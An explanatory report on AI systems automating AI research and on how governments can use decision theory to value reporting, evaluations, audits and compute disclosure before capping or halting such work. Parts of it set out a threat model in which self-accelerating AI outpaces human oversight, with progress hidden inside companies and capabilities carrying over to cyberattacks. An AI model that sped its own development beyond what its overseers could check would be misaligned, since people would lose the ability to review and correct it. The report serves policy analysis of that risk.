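# The value of information from reporting, evaluations and compute disclosure before governments restrict self-accelerating AI

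## What are the cheap and the costly responses to AI that speeds up its own development?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. Leading AI companies already do this on a large scale. Progress could speed up as better AI does more of the research and the research produces better AI, but nobody knows how far the speed-up would go. Governments can spend a little on finding out, by requiring reports, testing models and asking companies how they use their computing power. Or they can cap or halt the research, which costs far more and may turn out to have been unnecessary.

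### How AI comes to do AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It divides the core work of a leading AI company between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code for the experiments, watch training runs for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly the same work as a sequence: researchers rank their ideas, design an experiment, run it and analyze the result, which suggests the next idea. Automation means that AI carries out any part of this sequence. It includes a chatbot that proposes hypotheses and would include a team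 of AI systems that handled every step.

AI has sped up the engineering part of its own development first. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contains some of the few hard numbers. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

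AI models still lag in research judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. People still pick the problems and decide which results to trust, which may be the most important part of the work.

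### Why progress could feed on itself

Suppose an AI system improves the software used to build AI. The next model is then more capable and finds further improvements for the model after it. Chan and colleagues add that a company could run many copies of an automated researcher at once, day and night, as long as it had the chips. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, predicted in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

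Self-acceleration is AI progress that speeds up because AI does more of the research behind it. The more common term, recursive self-improvement, usually means that an AI system designs a better system, which then designs an even better one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls a working group whose members soon had to ask each other what they meant by the term. He notes that if it covers a process in which people still perform some of the steps, recursive self-improvement seems to have arrived already. Self-acceleration is a matter of degree, so using that term doesn't require settling whether people can still be involved.

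The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up could slow the loop, a limit known in computer science as Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times as fast, the project still needs 55% of its original time, so it finishes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace. At Anthropic, human review became the new bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code. Experiments also need computing power, which AI labor cannot supply. Forecasters disagree about whether the loop will keep accelerating, level off or keep meeting new obstacles.

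Toner and colleagues say governments should care because people would understand and check less of the research and have less time to react to its results. Companies also tend to use new models internally before releasing them, so a large acceleration could happen inside a company with few outward signs until the resulting systems went into use.

### Signs of it in late 2026

The most direct evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. From mid-August to late October 2026, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models)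 does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

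Anthropic wrote, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. She also estimates how much faster the researchers must have become. Computing power also contributes to progress, so doubling the overall rate requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labor is the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so her guess for today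 is about ten times. Her model is rough, though informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve.

Outsiders could not see any of this a few months earlier. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, noted that as of August 2026, independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up, while Anthropic's own benchmarks did.

### The escalation ladder

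An escalation ladder is a series of government responses, from cheap and mild to costly and restrictive, in which the government decides in advance which findings would move it up the ladder. The cheap responses mainly gather information, and the costly ones restrict development. IFP recommends that US officials draft "if-then" commitments of this kind, in which a given level of capability or risk triggers a given response.

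| Rung | Who pays | How fast it can start | How easily a government can undo it | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Companies, in staff time; a small public office reads the reports | Months, once a law passes | Easily | California's SB 53, under which companies publish their safety frameworks |
| Government evaluations | Taxpayers; companies provide access | Weeks or months, where a testing body exists | Easily | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department |
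| Disclosure of computing power | Companies | Months | Easily, though leaked secrets stay out | Confidential reports on compute use, which Chan and colleagues recommend |
| Audits | Companies, donors or taxpayers | Months | Easily | METR's review of an Anthropic risk report |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators' funders; companies provide access and staff time | Months | Easily | METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic |
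| Cap on computing power for AI research | Companies, and everyone who would have gained from faster progress | Months at home; years if other countries must join | The rule, quickly; the lost time and lost lead, hardly | "Pacing", a softer relative that IFP proposes |
| Moratorium | The same groups, on a larger scale | At once for one company; years for a verified international halt | As for a cap, with larger losses | Anthropic's offer to pause if its rivals verifiably do |

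The speeds are rough and depend on how much law and staff a country already has. The large increase in cost comes after embedded evaluators. IFP asks for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would pay for a staff of 184, and wants some of them placed inside the AI companies. That is a small sum for a national government. A cap or a moratorium could delay new medicines and economic growth, and those losses would not appear in any budget. If a country restricts its own companies alone, they may also lose their lead to companies elsewhere.

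The middle rungs show how much an outside reviewer can add. METR audited part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A government with a rule tied to that threshold would want to know about the disagreement.

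People use the word "pacing" loosely. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. In IFP's version of pacing, officials would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. Past a set threshold, incentives would steer computing power and talent away from that research and towards safety work or the wider use of existing AI. This is gentler than a hard cap, because total progress might still be faster than it is today.

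### What a cheap rung is for

Reports, evaluations and disclosures of how companies divide their chips between research and paying customers do little by themselves to make AI systems safer. A company that must describe its safeguards may improve them first, and IFP expects wider disclosure to help outside scientists with their own safety research, but these effects are modest next to the danger that worries people. Most of the value of these cheap responses comes from helping governments make better decisions about the costly ones, such as restrictions.

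A government can err by leaving dangerous self-acceleration alone or by restricting research that was never going to be dangerous. IFP worries about both errors. It warns that if serious harm appears and officials have prepared nothing, public pressure may lead to crude restrictions, and it cites a recently proposed ban on AI data centers. Good information reduces both errors, but it cannot improve the decision if ministers would impose a cap, or refuse one, whatever evaluators found.

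### Prior and posterior

Judging how much a piece of evidence should change a decision requires probabilities, which here mean degrees of confidence between 0 and 100%. The prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards.

Suppose someone is planning a picnic in a place where it rains on 20 days out of 100. Before she looks outside, her prior for rain is 20%. Dark clouds fill the morning sky on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days. Out of 100 days, then, 16 are cloudy and wet (80% of 20) and another 16 are cloudy and dry (20% of 80). If she sees dark clouds, her posterior for rain is 16 out of 32, or 50%. The other 68 days start clear and only 4 of them turn wet, so if she sees a clear sky, her posterior falls to about 6%.

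It is worth looking out of the window, even though that keeps nobody dry, because she might move the picnic indoors if the chance of rain is 50% but would not if it is 6%.

The same clouds are weaker evidence of rain where rain is rare. With a prior of 2%, they raise the probability only to about 7.5%. Two people can therefore look at the same sky, reason correctly and still disagree, as often happens with AI. METR's finding of a doubled pace is evidence for dangerous self-acceleration, but someone who thought this very unlikely beforehand can accept the finding in full and still think it unlikely.

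The picnic planner knows how often clouds come before rain, but nobody has a similar record for AI. Toner and colleagues found that the workshop's participants could fit almost any result to their existing views. When a model struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress could see a basic limit, while those who expected fast progress could blame clumsy software that someone would soon fix. If a finding is equally likely under both views, it doesn't change the probability of either, and the money spent on it is wasted.

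The participants still agreed that collecting evidence would be highly valuable, and some of their suggestions would help distinguish between the two views, such as tracking which tasks human researchers still perform. If new kinds of human work keep appearing as AI takes over the old ones, people will probably remain central to the research for some time. They are less likely to if the list of human tasks only gets shorter.

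## How is the value of a piece of information calculated?

Information is useful to a decision maker if it lowers the expected loss from her choice, which is the average loss across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To value a test or a report, a government compares the expected loss of choosing now with the expected loss of choosing after it sees the result, and it should pay at most the difference.

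Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out the definitions for business problems, such as whether to accept a batch of purchased parts without knowing how many are defective. Ronald Howard gave a shorter account in *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984). He was reacting to Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures information by probabilities alone. If an investor is as likely to lose all her savings as to eat whale steak for supper, news of either contains the same amount of information by Shannon's measure, but she would presumably pay much more to hear about the savings.

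In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (in millions of dollars, say), and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. Learning its own costs before bidding would add only 1/96 to that, while learning the rival's bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit. The range for the rival's bid is only twice as wide as the range for the costs, but the bid is 27 times as valuable to know, because the company can then choose whether to win the contract by bidding just below its rival.

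### A government with two choices

The numbers in the following example only illustrate the calculation. Nobody has estimated them from data.

In a simplified example, a government must either let AI research automation continue or restrict it. The government's prior probability that self-acceleration is dangerous, rather than harmless, is 10%. If it is dangerous and the government does nothing, the loss is 1,000 units. Restriction would cut this loss to 200 rather than zero, because it works imperfectly and does some harm itself. Restricting harmless research causes a loss of 100 units.

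| Choice | Loss if dangerous (10%) | Loss if harmless (90%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Restrict | 200 | 100 | 110 |

The expected loss is 100 if the research continues (10% of 1,000) and 110 if the government restricts it (10% of 200 plus 90% of 100). Without more information, the government should let the research continue, though the difference is small.

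A slightly higher prior would reverse that choice. If p is the probability of danger, the two choices are equally good when

1,000p = 200p + 100(1 − p)

which gives p = 1/9, or about 11.1%. This is the decision threshold, the probability of danger above which restricting is the better choice. In general,

decision threshold = C / (C + H)

where C is the cost of restricting needlessly (here 100) and H is the harm that restriction would prevent if the danger were real (here 1,000 − 200 = 800). The threshold is low because missing a real danger costs eight times as much as a needless restriction.

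So a government does not need to think danger is likely before it restricts the research. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that people treat conventional cut-offs such as 0.05 and 0.95 with "superstitious awe" regardless of the stakes. If this government required 95% certainty of danger, it would let the research continue even when the probability of danger was 50%. Its expected loss would then be 500, compared with 150 if it restricted the research.

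The threshold depends only on C and H. If the danger is real, the government loses 200 whatever it does, so that loss doesn't affect the choice. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the avoidable part of a loss the opportunity loss, which is the difference between the result of a choice and the result the best choice would have had. They point out that it is often much easier to estimate than the total loss. A shop deciding how much stock to order can ignore the paperwork that comes with an order of any size. Similarly, a government needs to estimate how much damage a restriction would prevent, which is still hard, but not the total damage that dangerous self-acceleration would do.

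All the losses, including the cost of the information, have to be in the same unit, but it doesn't have to be money. In one of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples, the director of a clinic deciding whether to switch to a new drug counts everything in patients cured, including the patients who do worse because of a trial. A loss of 1,000 units must also be ten times as bad as a loss of 100. If a government thinks a catastrophe is worse than its economic damage suggests, it should raise the loss it assigns to the catastrophe before calculating the value of the information.

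### What the whole truth would be worth

Suppose the government could learn for certain, before choosing, whether self-acceleration was dangerous. There is a 10% chance that it would learn of a real danger, restrict the research and lose 200. Otherwise it would let the research continue and lose nothing. Its expected loss would be 20, compared with 100 without the information, so the expected value of perfect information is 80.

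In symbols, let L(a, s) be the loss from action a when the true state of the world is s, and let P(s) be the prior for that state. The expected value of perfect information is

minₐ Σₛ P(s) L(a, s) − Σₛ P(s) minₐ L(a, s)

where Σ means "add up over all the possibilities" and min means "take the smallest". The first term is the expected loss of the best single choice made now. In the second term, the government picks the best action separately for each state, because it knows which state it is in. With two actions and two states, the formula shrinks to pH if the prior is below the threshold and (1 − p)C if it is above. Here it gives 10% of 800, which is again 80.

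No report, evaluation or disclosure about the danger can be worth more than 80 units to this government. Howard imagined buying the truth from a clairvoyant and compared her to the Carnot engine, the ideal against which engineers judge real heat engines. The limit is quick to calculate because it requires only the prior and the losses. The government can therefore reject any measure that costs more than 80 units without first studying how accurate it is.

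The expected value of perfect information is highest, at about 89, when the prior is exactly at the threshold. It falls to 8 for a government that puts the danger at 1% and to 10 for one that puts it at 90%. Both governments are already fairly sure what to do, so learning the truth would probably not change their decisions.

### What an imperfect signal is worth

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the government can commission an evaluation with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. Under Raiffa and Schlaifer's method, before paying for the evaluation, the government finds the best choice for each possible result and weights the resulting losses by how likely each result is.

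Out of 1,000 cases like this one, self-acceleration is dangerous in 100 and harmless in 900. The evaluation raises an alarm in 80 of the dangerous cases and 180 of the harmless ones, so the posterior after an alarm is 80 out of 260, or 31%. That is well above the threshold, so the government should restrict the research. Only 20 of the 740 cases without an alarm are dangerous, so the posterior there is 2.7% and the government should let the research continue.

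The next table splits the expected loss of each choice between the two results. Each entry is weighted by the chance of its result. For example, the 34 is an 8% chance of losing 200 plus an 18% chance of losing 100.

| Choice | Alarm (26%) | No alarm (74%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Restrict | 34 | 76 | 110 |
| Better choice after each result | 34 | 20 | 54 |

Without the evaluation, the best available total is 100. With it, the government can restrict after an alarm and continue otherwise, for a total of 54. The expected value of sample information, which is the value of seeing this imperfect signal before choosing, is therefore 46. The general formula is

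minₐ Σₛ P(s) L(a, s) − Σₖ P(k) minₐ Σₛ P(s | k) L(a, s)

where k stands for a result the test might return, P(k) for its probability and P(s | k) for the posterior after seeing it.

A shortcut works for any government that would otherwise let the research continue. If d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the value of the signal is

pdH − (1 − p)fC

or zero if that comes out negative, because the government can always ignore the alarm. With the numbers above, this is 80d − 90f. Catching real dangers saves 64, needless restrictions after false alarms cost 18, and the difference is 46. The shortcut also shows which improvements to a test are worth most. Raising the detection rate by ten percentage points would add 8 to the value, while lowering the false alarm rate by ten points would add 9.

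The evaluation's value of 46 comes entirely from the cases with an alarm, where restricting rather than continuing reduces the expected loss from 308 to 131. When the evaluation is reassuring, the government continues, as it would have done anyway, and Raiffa and Schlaifer assign a value of zero to any result that leaves the choice unchanged. A government with a prior of 20% would instead restrict unless something reassured it. The same evaluation is worth 32 to that government, all from the cases without an alarm.

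Subtracting the cost of the test gives its net value, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling:

net value = expected value of sample information − expected cost of getting it

If the evaluation costs 5 units, its net value is 41. The government would still make some mistakes, losing an expected 16 avoidable units from missed dangers and 18 from needless restrictions. No further test could save more than those 34 units. The values of separate measures don't simply add up. Howard's bidder would gain 29/96 from learning both unknowns, slightly more than the sum of the gains from learning each alone. Measures that overlap can be worth less than the sum of their separate values.

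### What happens as the signal gets weaker

Suppose the detection rate is only 60% and the false alarm rate is 50%. An alarm raises the probability of danger from 10% to 11.8%, just enough to cross the threshold, so the government should still restrict. But it would restrict needlessly so often that the evaluation is worth only 3. If the evaluation costs 5, the government is better off without it.

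With rates of 55% and 50%, an alarm raises the probability to 10.9% and its absence lowers it to 9.1%. The government has learned something about the danger, but both probabilities are below the threshold, so it continues in either case and the evaluation is worth nothing. If it acted on the alarm anyway, its expected loss would rise from 100 to 101.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Posterior after alarm | Posterior without alarm | Best choice after alarm | Value |
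|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 30.8% | 2.7% | Restrict | 46 |
| 60% | 50% | 11.8% | 8.2% | Restrict | 3 |
| 55% | 50% | 10.9% | 9.1% | Continue | 0 |

For this government, a signal is useful only if an alarm is more than 1.125 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not. That ratio is 1.2 for the evaluation worth 3 and 1.1 for the evaluation worth nothing.

The required ratio is very low only because the prior of 10% was already so close to the threshold. A government with a prior of 1% would need a ratio above about 12. Even the first evaluation, with a ratio of 4, would then be worth nothing, so people who disagree about the danger will often disagree about the value of the tests too.

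### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal decision maker

In these cases, the evaluation's value was never negative before subtracting its cost. I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that this holds in general. An ideal decision maker should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding.

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose one gambler knows only that a champion jockey will ride a certain horse, while another knows that and much more about the race. If each correctly calculates the horse's probability of winning from what he knows, why is the second gambler's probability a better guide to betting? Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reviews Good's proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish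 logician Janina Hosiasson.

The table with the two results contains the whole idea of the proof. A government that chooses without the evaluation has to pick one row and accept both of its entries. A government that waits for the result can take the smaller entry in each column. Adding up the smallest entry in every column can never give more than the total of any single row:

Σₖ minₐ g(a, k) ≤ minₐ Σₖ g(a, k)

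where g(a, k) is the entry for action a and result k. The two sides are equal when one row is at least as good in every column, as with the evaluation that was worth nothing. Otherwise the government gains by looking.

Skyrms explains the theorem with a graph in *The Value of Knowledge*. In a version for this example, the horizontal axis shows the probability of danger and the vertical axis shows the expected loss of the best choice. The line climbs steeply from 0 to about 111 at the threshold, then rises more gently to 200 because the government starts restricting.

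A test replaces the prior with one of several posteriors, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the prior. The first evaluation has a 26% chance of moving the government's estimate to 30.8% and a 74% chance of moving it to 2.7%, which averages to 10%. A straight line joining those two points on the graph passes below the bend. At 10%, the line is at 54 and the graph is at 100, so the evaluation is worth the difference, 46. With the weakest evaluation, both posteriors lie on the steep part of the graph, so there is no gap and the evaluation is worth nothing.

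*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) defines the value of information this way for any decision. Each action's expected result is a straight line on the graph, and the best expected result follows whichever line is highest. The graph of the best result can therefore only bend upward, so information never makes the decision worse on average.

Good's guarantee applies only to the average. In 180 of the 1,000 cases, the first evaluation raises a false alarm and the government loses 100 that it would otherwise have kept. The government still gains on average because in another 80 cases it avoids a loss of 800.

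The proof also depends on several assumptions, which Skyrms lists. One is that the test must not change the thing it measures or the options that remain afterwards. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry but lights it to check, so it can't be used when it is needed.

The decision maker must also be certain that she will draw the right conclusion from the evidence and then choose the best action. Skyrms gives the counterexample of a prisoner who expects his captor to tamper with his brain so that he will believe the opposite of whatever a test finds. The prisoner has good reason to avoid the test. A minister who expects her colleagues to panic at any warning has a similar but weaker reason to avoid information.

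London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, add that the choice must not alter the probabilities of the states. Skyrms uses a thought experiment, Newcomb's problem, to show what can go wrong when it does. A player can take a closed box, or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if she expected the player to leave the open one behind. Before he chooses, she offers to let him look inside the closed box. Some decision theorists say the player should treat his choice as evidence of what is in that box. On that view he should refuse to look, because he knows that after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

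Governments will rarely face anything so strange, but two of the other exceptions that London and Mohseni mention are more likely to apply to them. The guarantee can fail for someone who cannot settle on a single prior, which is common in debates about AI. It can also fail when other people react to the information or to the act of collecting it, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. A government is not a single ideal decision maker, and the companies and foreign rivals it watches can respond in ways that leave everyone worse off. Good's theorem is still a reason to expect free information to help, and anyone who thinks a particular measure would do harm should be able to say which assumption fails.

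### Three conditions for a positive value

Ignoring its costs, a measure has positive value to an ideal decision maker if the decision is still open, at least one possible result would change it, and that result would arrive in time.

A decision is open only if the government could take at least two different actions. If the law gives it no power to restrict AI research, the table has no "restrict" row, and even perfect information is worth nothing for this choice. The same is true if ministers have already promised a moratorium and cannot back out. Passing a law that allows restrictions could therefore raise the value of every later evaluation.

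Officials can check whether any result would change their decision by writing down beforehand what they would do after each one. If the answers are all the same, the information isn't worth paying for. Drafting the "if-then" commitments that IFP recommends has the same benefit, because it requires officials to specify which findings would matter. The change must also improve the decision by the government's own standards. Imposing restrictions after the weakest alarm, for example, would make the decision worse.

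The formulas don't include time, so the need for a timely result is easy to overlook. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, states the theorem for someone who can postpone the decision until the result is in. The value of 46 units is based on the assumptions that waiting causes no loss and that restriction would still prevent 800 units of harm when the evaluation is finished. If restriction would prevent no harm by then, H is zero and the alarm has no value, however accurate it is. The chance of this happening is the delay risk, and a government has to allow for it before comparing a slow test's value with its price.

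## Which unknowns about self-acceleration would change a government's decision?

So far, the danger has been a single question with a yes or no answer. It really depends on at least five smaller questions, which a government can investigate separately:

- Will AI do most of the research that produces better AI?
- Will that make progress faster?
- Will progress keep getting faster, or will a bottleneck such as computing power stop it?
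- Will safety work and human oversight fall behind?
- Will AI that is good at AI research also be powerful in the outside world, for example at cyberattacks or biology?

Whether AI does all of the research is a separate question from whether progress speeds up. IFP thinks full automation might only keep progress on its current trend, because discoveries get harder or computing power runs short. A large acceleration can also begin before AI does all of the research. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked this possibility.

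### What one answer is worth

The value of resolving one unknown is how much the expected loss falls if the government learns the answer for certain, and nothing else, before choosing. The formula for an imperfect signal applies, with the answer in place of the test result, because even a certain answer to one question is an imperfect signal of danger while the other questions stay open.

The government in this example is the same as in the earlier one, with a prior of 10% and a decision threshold of 11.1%. Suppose self-acceleration is dangerous only if all five answers are yes, and the answers are independent. The probabilities in the next table are invented and multiply to about 10%.

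| Question | Chance of a yes | Chance of danger after a yes | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI do most of the research? | 95% | 10.5% | 0 |
| Will that make progress faster? | 70% | 14% | 20 |
| Will bottlenecks fail to stop the speed-up? | 60% | 17% | 30 |
| Will oversight fall behind? | 50% | 20% | 40 |
| Will research ability carry over? | 50% | 20% | 40 |

A no to any question rules out the danger, but this government was going to let the research continue anyway, so learning the answer is useful only if it is yes. A yes is often a false alarm, because one of the other conditions fails. If y is the chance of a yes, the value of learning the answer is 90 − 100y, or zero if that is negative.

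Answering the question about automation is worth nothing here, because even a yes would leave the probability of danger just below the threshold. News about how much code AI writes mostly bears on that question. The government would do better to spend its money on the questions about oversight and carry-over, because it has no idea what those answers are.

The weakest assumption is that the speed of progress and the adequacy of oversight are independent. Faster progress leaves less time to check new models, so evidence of a speed-up is also evidence that oversight will fall behind. This makes that evidence more valuable than the table shows.

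### Four trajectories

Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which AI research automation could develop.

| Trajectory | Who does the research | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over almost everything, and faster research removes each bottleneck soon after it appears | Research productivity rises by perhaps 20% at first, then 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more | Each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off fairly early |
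| Amdahl's law | AI takes over some tasks but not others, such as devising whole research programs or running data centers | Faster than before, but manageable |
| Expanding pie | AI takes over the old tasks, while further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Possibly very fast, with people still central |

A government choosing between restricting the research and letting it continue doesn't need to know which of the four scenarios is right. It would probably let the research continue under both the fizzle and Amdahl's law, so evidence that only distinguishes those two probably wouldn't change its decision. An explosion is the clearest case for restriction. The expanding pie is harder to judge, because people still do essential work and can refuse to go on if they notice problems, but very fast progress may not leave them time to do so.

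### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not settle which trajectory is right, because each camp can explain away contrary evidence. People who expect an explosion point out that AI is taking over a growing share of research tasks. People who expect a plateau reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and grade, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner. If nobody has seen a serious bottleneck, that may be because none exists or because none has begun to matter yet.

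The blog post *METR Time Horizons* gives a reasonable example of such an explanation. It reports that the length of task AI models can complete was growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024, and takes this as a sign that very capable AI may be only a few years away. But it also predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and could not keep doing so once it used a sizable share of their computing power.

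The workshop took place in July 2025, before most of the evidence of a speed-up existed, and its conclusion is too pessimistic for some kinds of evidence. An observation helps to decide between trajectories whenever they give it clearly different probabilities. Toner and colleagues gave no probabilities, but their descriptions suggest roughly these:

| Observation | Explosion | Fizzle | Amdahl's law | Expanding pie |
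|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes nearly all the code | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| The pace of progress doubles once | Likely | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| The speed-up keeps growing for another year, without faster growth in computing power | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| AI chooses research directions as well as people do | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
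| People keep finding new kinds of essential work | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |

Suppose an official gives each of four trajectories a 25% chance. She then learns that the speed-up has kept growing for another year, which she had thought 80% likely under an explosion, 40% under an expanding pie and 10% under each of the other two. Her probability of an explosion rises to 57%. Learning that AI writes nearly all the code would have left it at 25%.

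The speed-up in research also limits how much of the work can still be a bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, research can go S times as fast only if AI has sped up at least 1 − 1/S of the work, which is half for a doubling, three quarters for a factor of four and 90% for a factor of ten. Anyone who believes in a bottleneck can say in advance the largest speed-up it allows, and a larger one would refute that version of the theory.

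A more direct test is to check whether AI has become better at improving AI. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls this a swap test. Researchers give an earlier and a later version of an automated improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the systems that the two versions produce. These controls matter because this year's model could beat last year's just by having more computing power or a better starting point. Growing gains across a series of swap tests would be evidence of compounding, which distinguishes an explosion from a fizzle.

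Few researchers run this test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 compared earlier and later procedures from the same starting point and with the same budget. These are mostly small academic systems. A swap test on a leading company's research process would need the company's help and a lot of computing power.

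### How much of the research can AI do?

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes about half the time. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months over the long run. The Decoder reports that Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026.

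That was about as far as METR's tasks could measure, even though the answers are becoming more important. The estimates for long tasks were also weaker, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI automates over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested dates around 2028. These forecasts differ mainly in timing, which affects how quickly a government must prepare. A government that already expects extensive automation would learn little from another report predicting it.

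### Is AI making progress faster?

Completing tasks is different from speeding up research, and the effect of AI on individual workers has been hard to measure. In a randomized trial by METR, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced software developers down. A follow-up suggested that newer models sped developers up, but some declined to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR (2026) therefore called its new estimate a likely lower bound. It later described the method as unreliable, partly because many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once.

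Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's impressions. Respondents to METR's (2026) survey thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly developers had judged their own speed in earlier research.

Research productivity can also be estimated from code output. METR (2026) calculated what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would imply if researchers used to spend half their time coding. A standard economic model implies that research productivity would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If AI mostly speeds up the less important code, the factor is between 2.3 and 2.7. It would be lower still if AI writes wordier code, and higher if AI also helps with other work.

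None of this measures the overall pace of progress. The best public measure of that is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method and suggests using it to detect the kind of acceleration that automating AI research might cause.

According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for older kinds of model. The faster progress coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and probably had little to do with AI doing research. A doubling in the pace of progress is therefore weak evidence of self-acceleration unless investigators can rule out a new technique as the cause.

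In June 2026 the top score was 162.5, within two points of what steady growth since September 2024 would have produced. This fits IFP's report that Epoch AI's data showed no recent speed-up as of August. But even a doubling of the rate would take months to show up clearly. Five months of growth would add about 6 points at 14 points a year and about 12 at twice that rate, while Epoch AI's margins of error for the leading models in June were about three points either way.

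METR's study of Anthropic, which used Anthropic's version of the same index and included unreleased models, partly explains why the public data had looked so steady. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress at the old rate before and after. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern. Public scores lag behind the progress they track, in this case by months.

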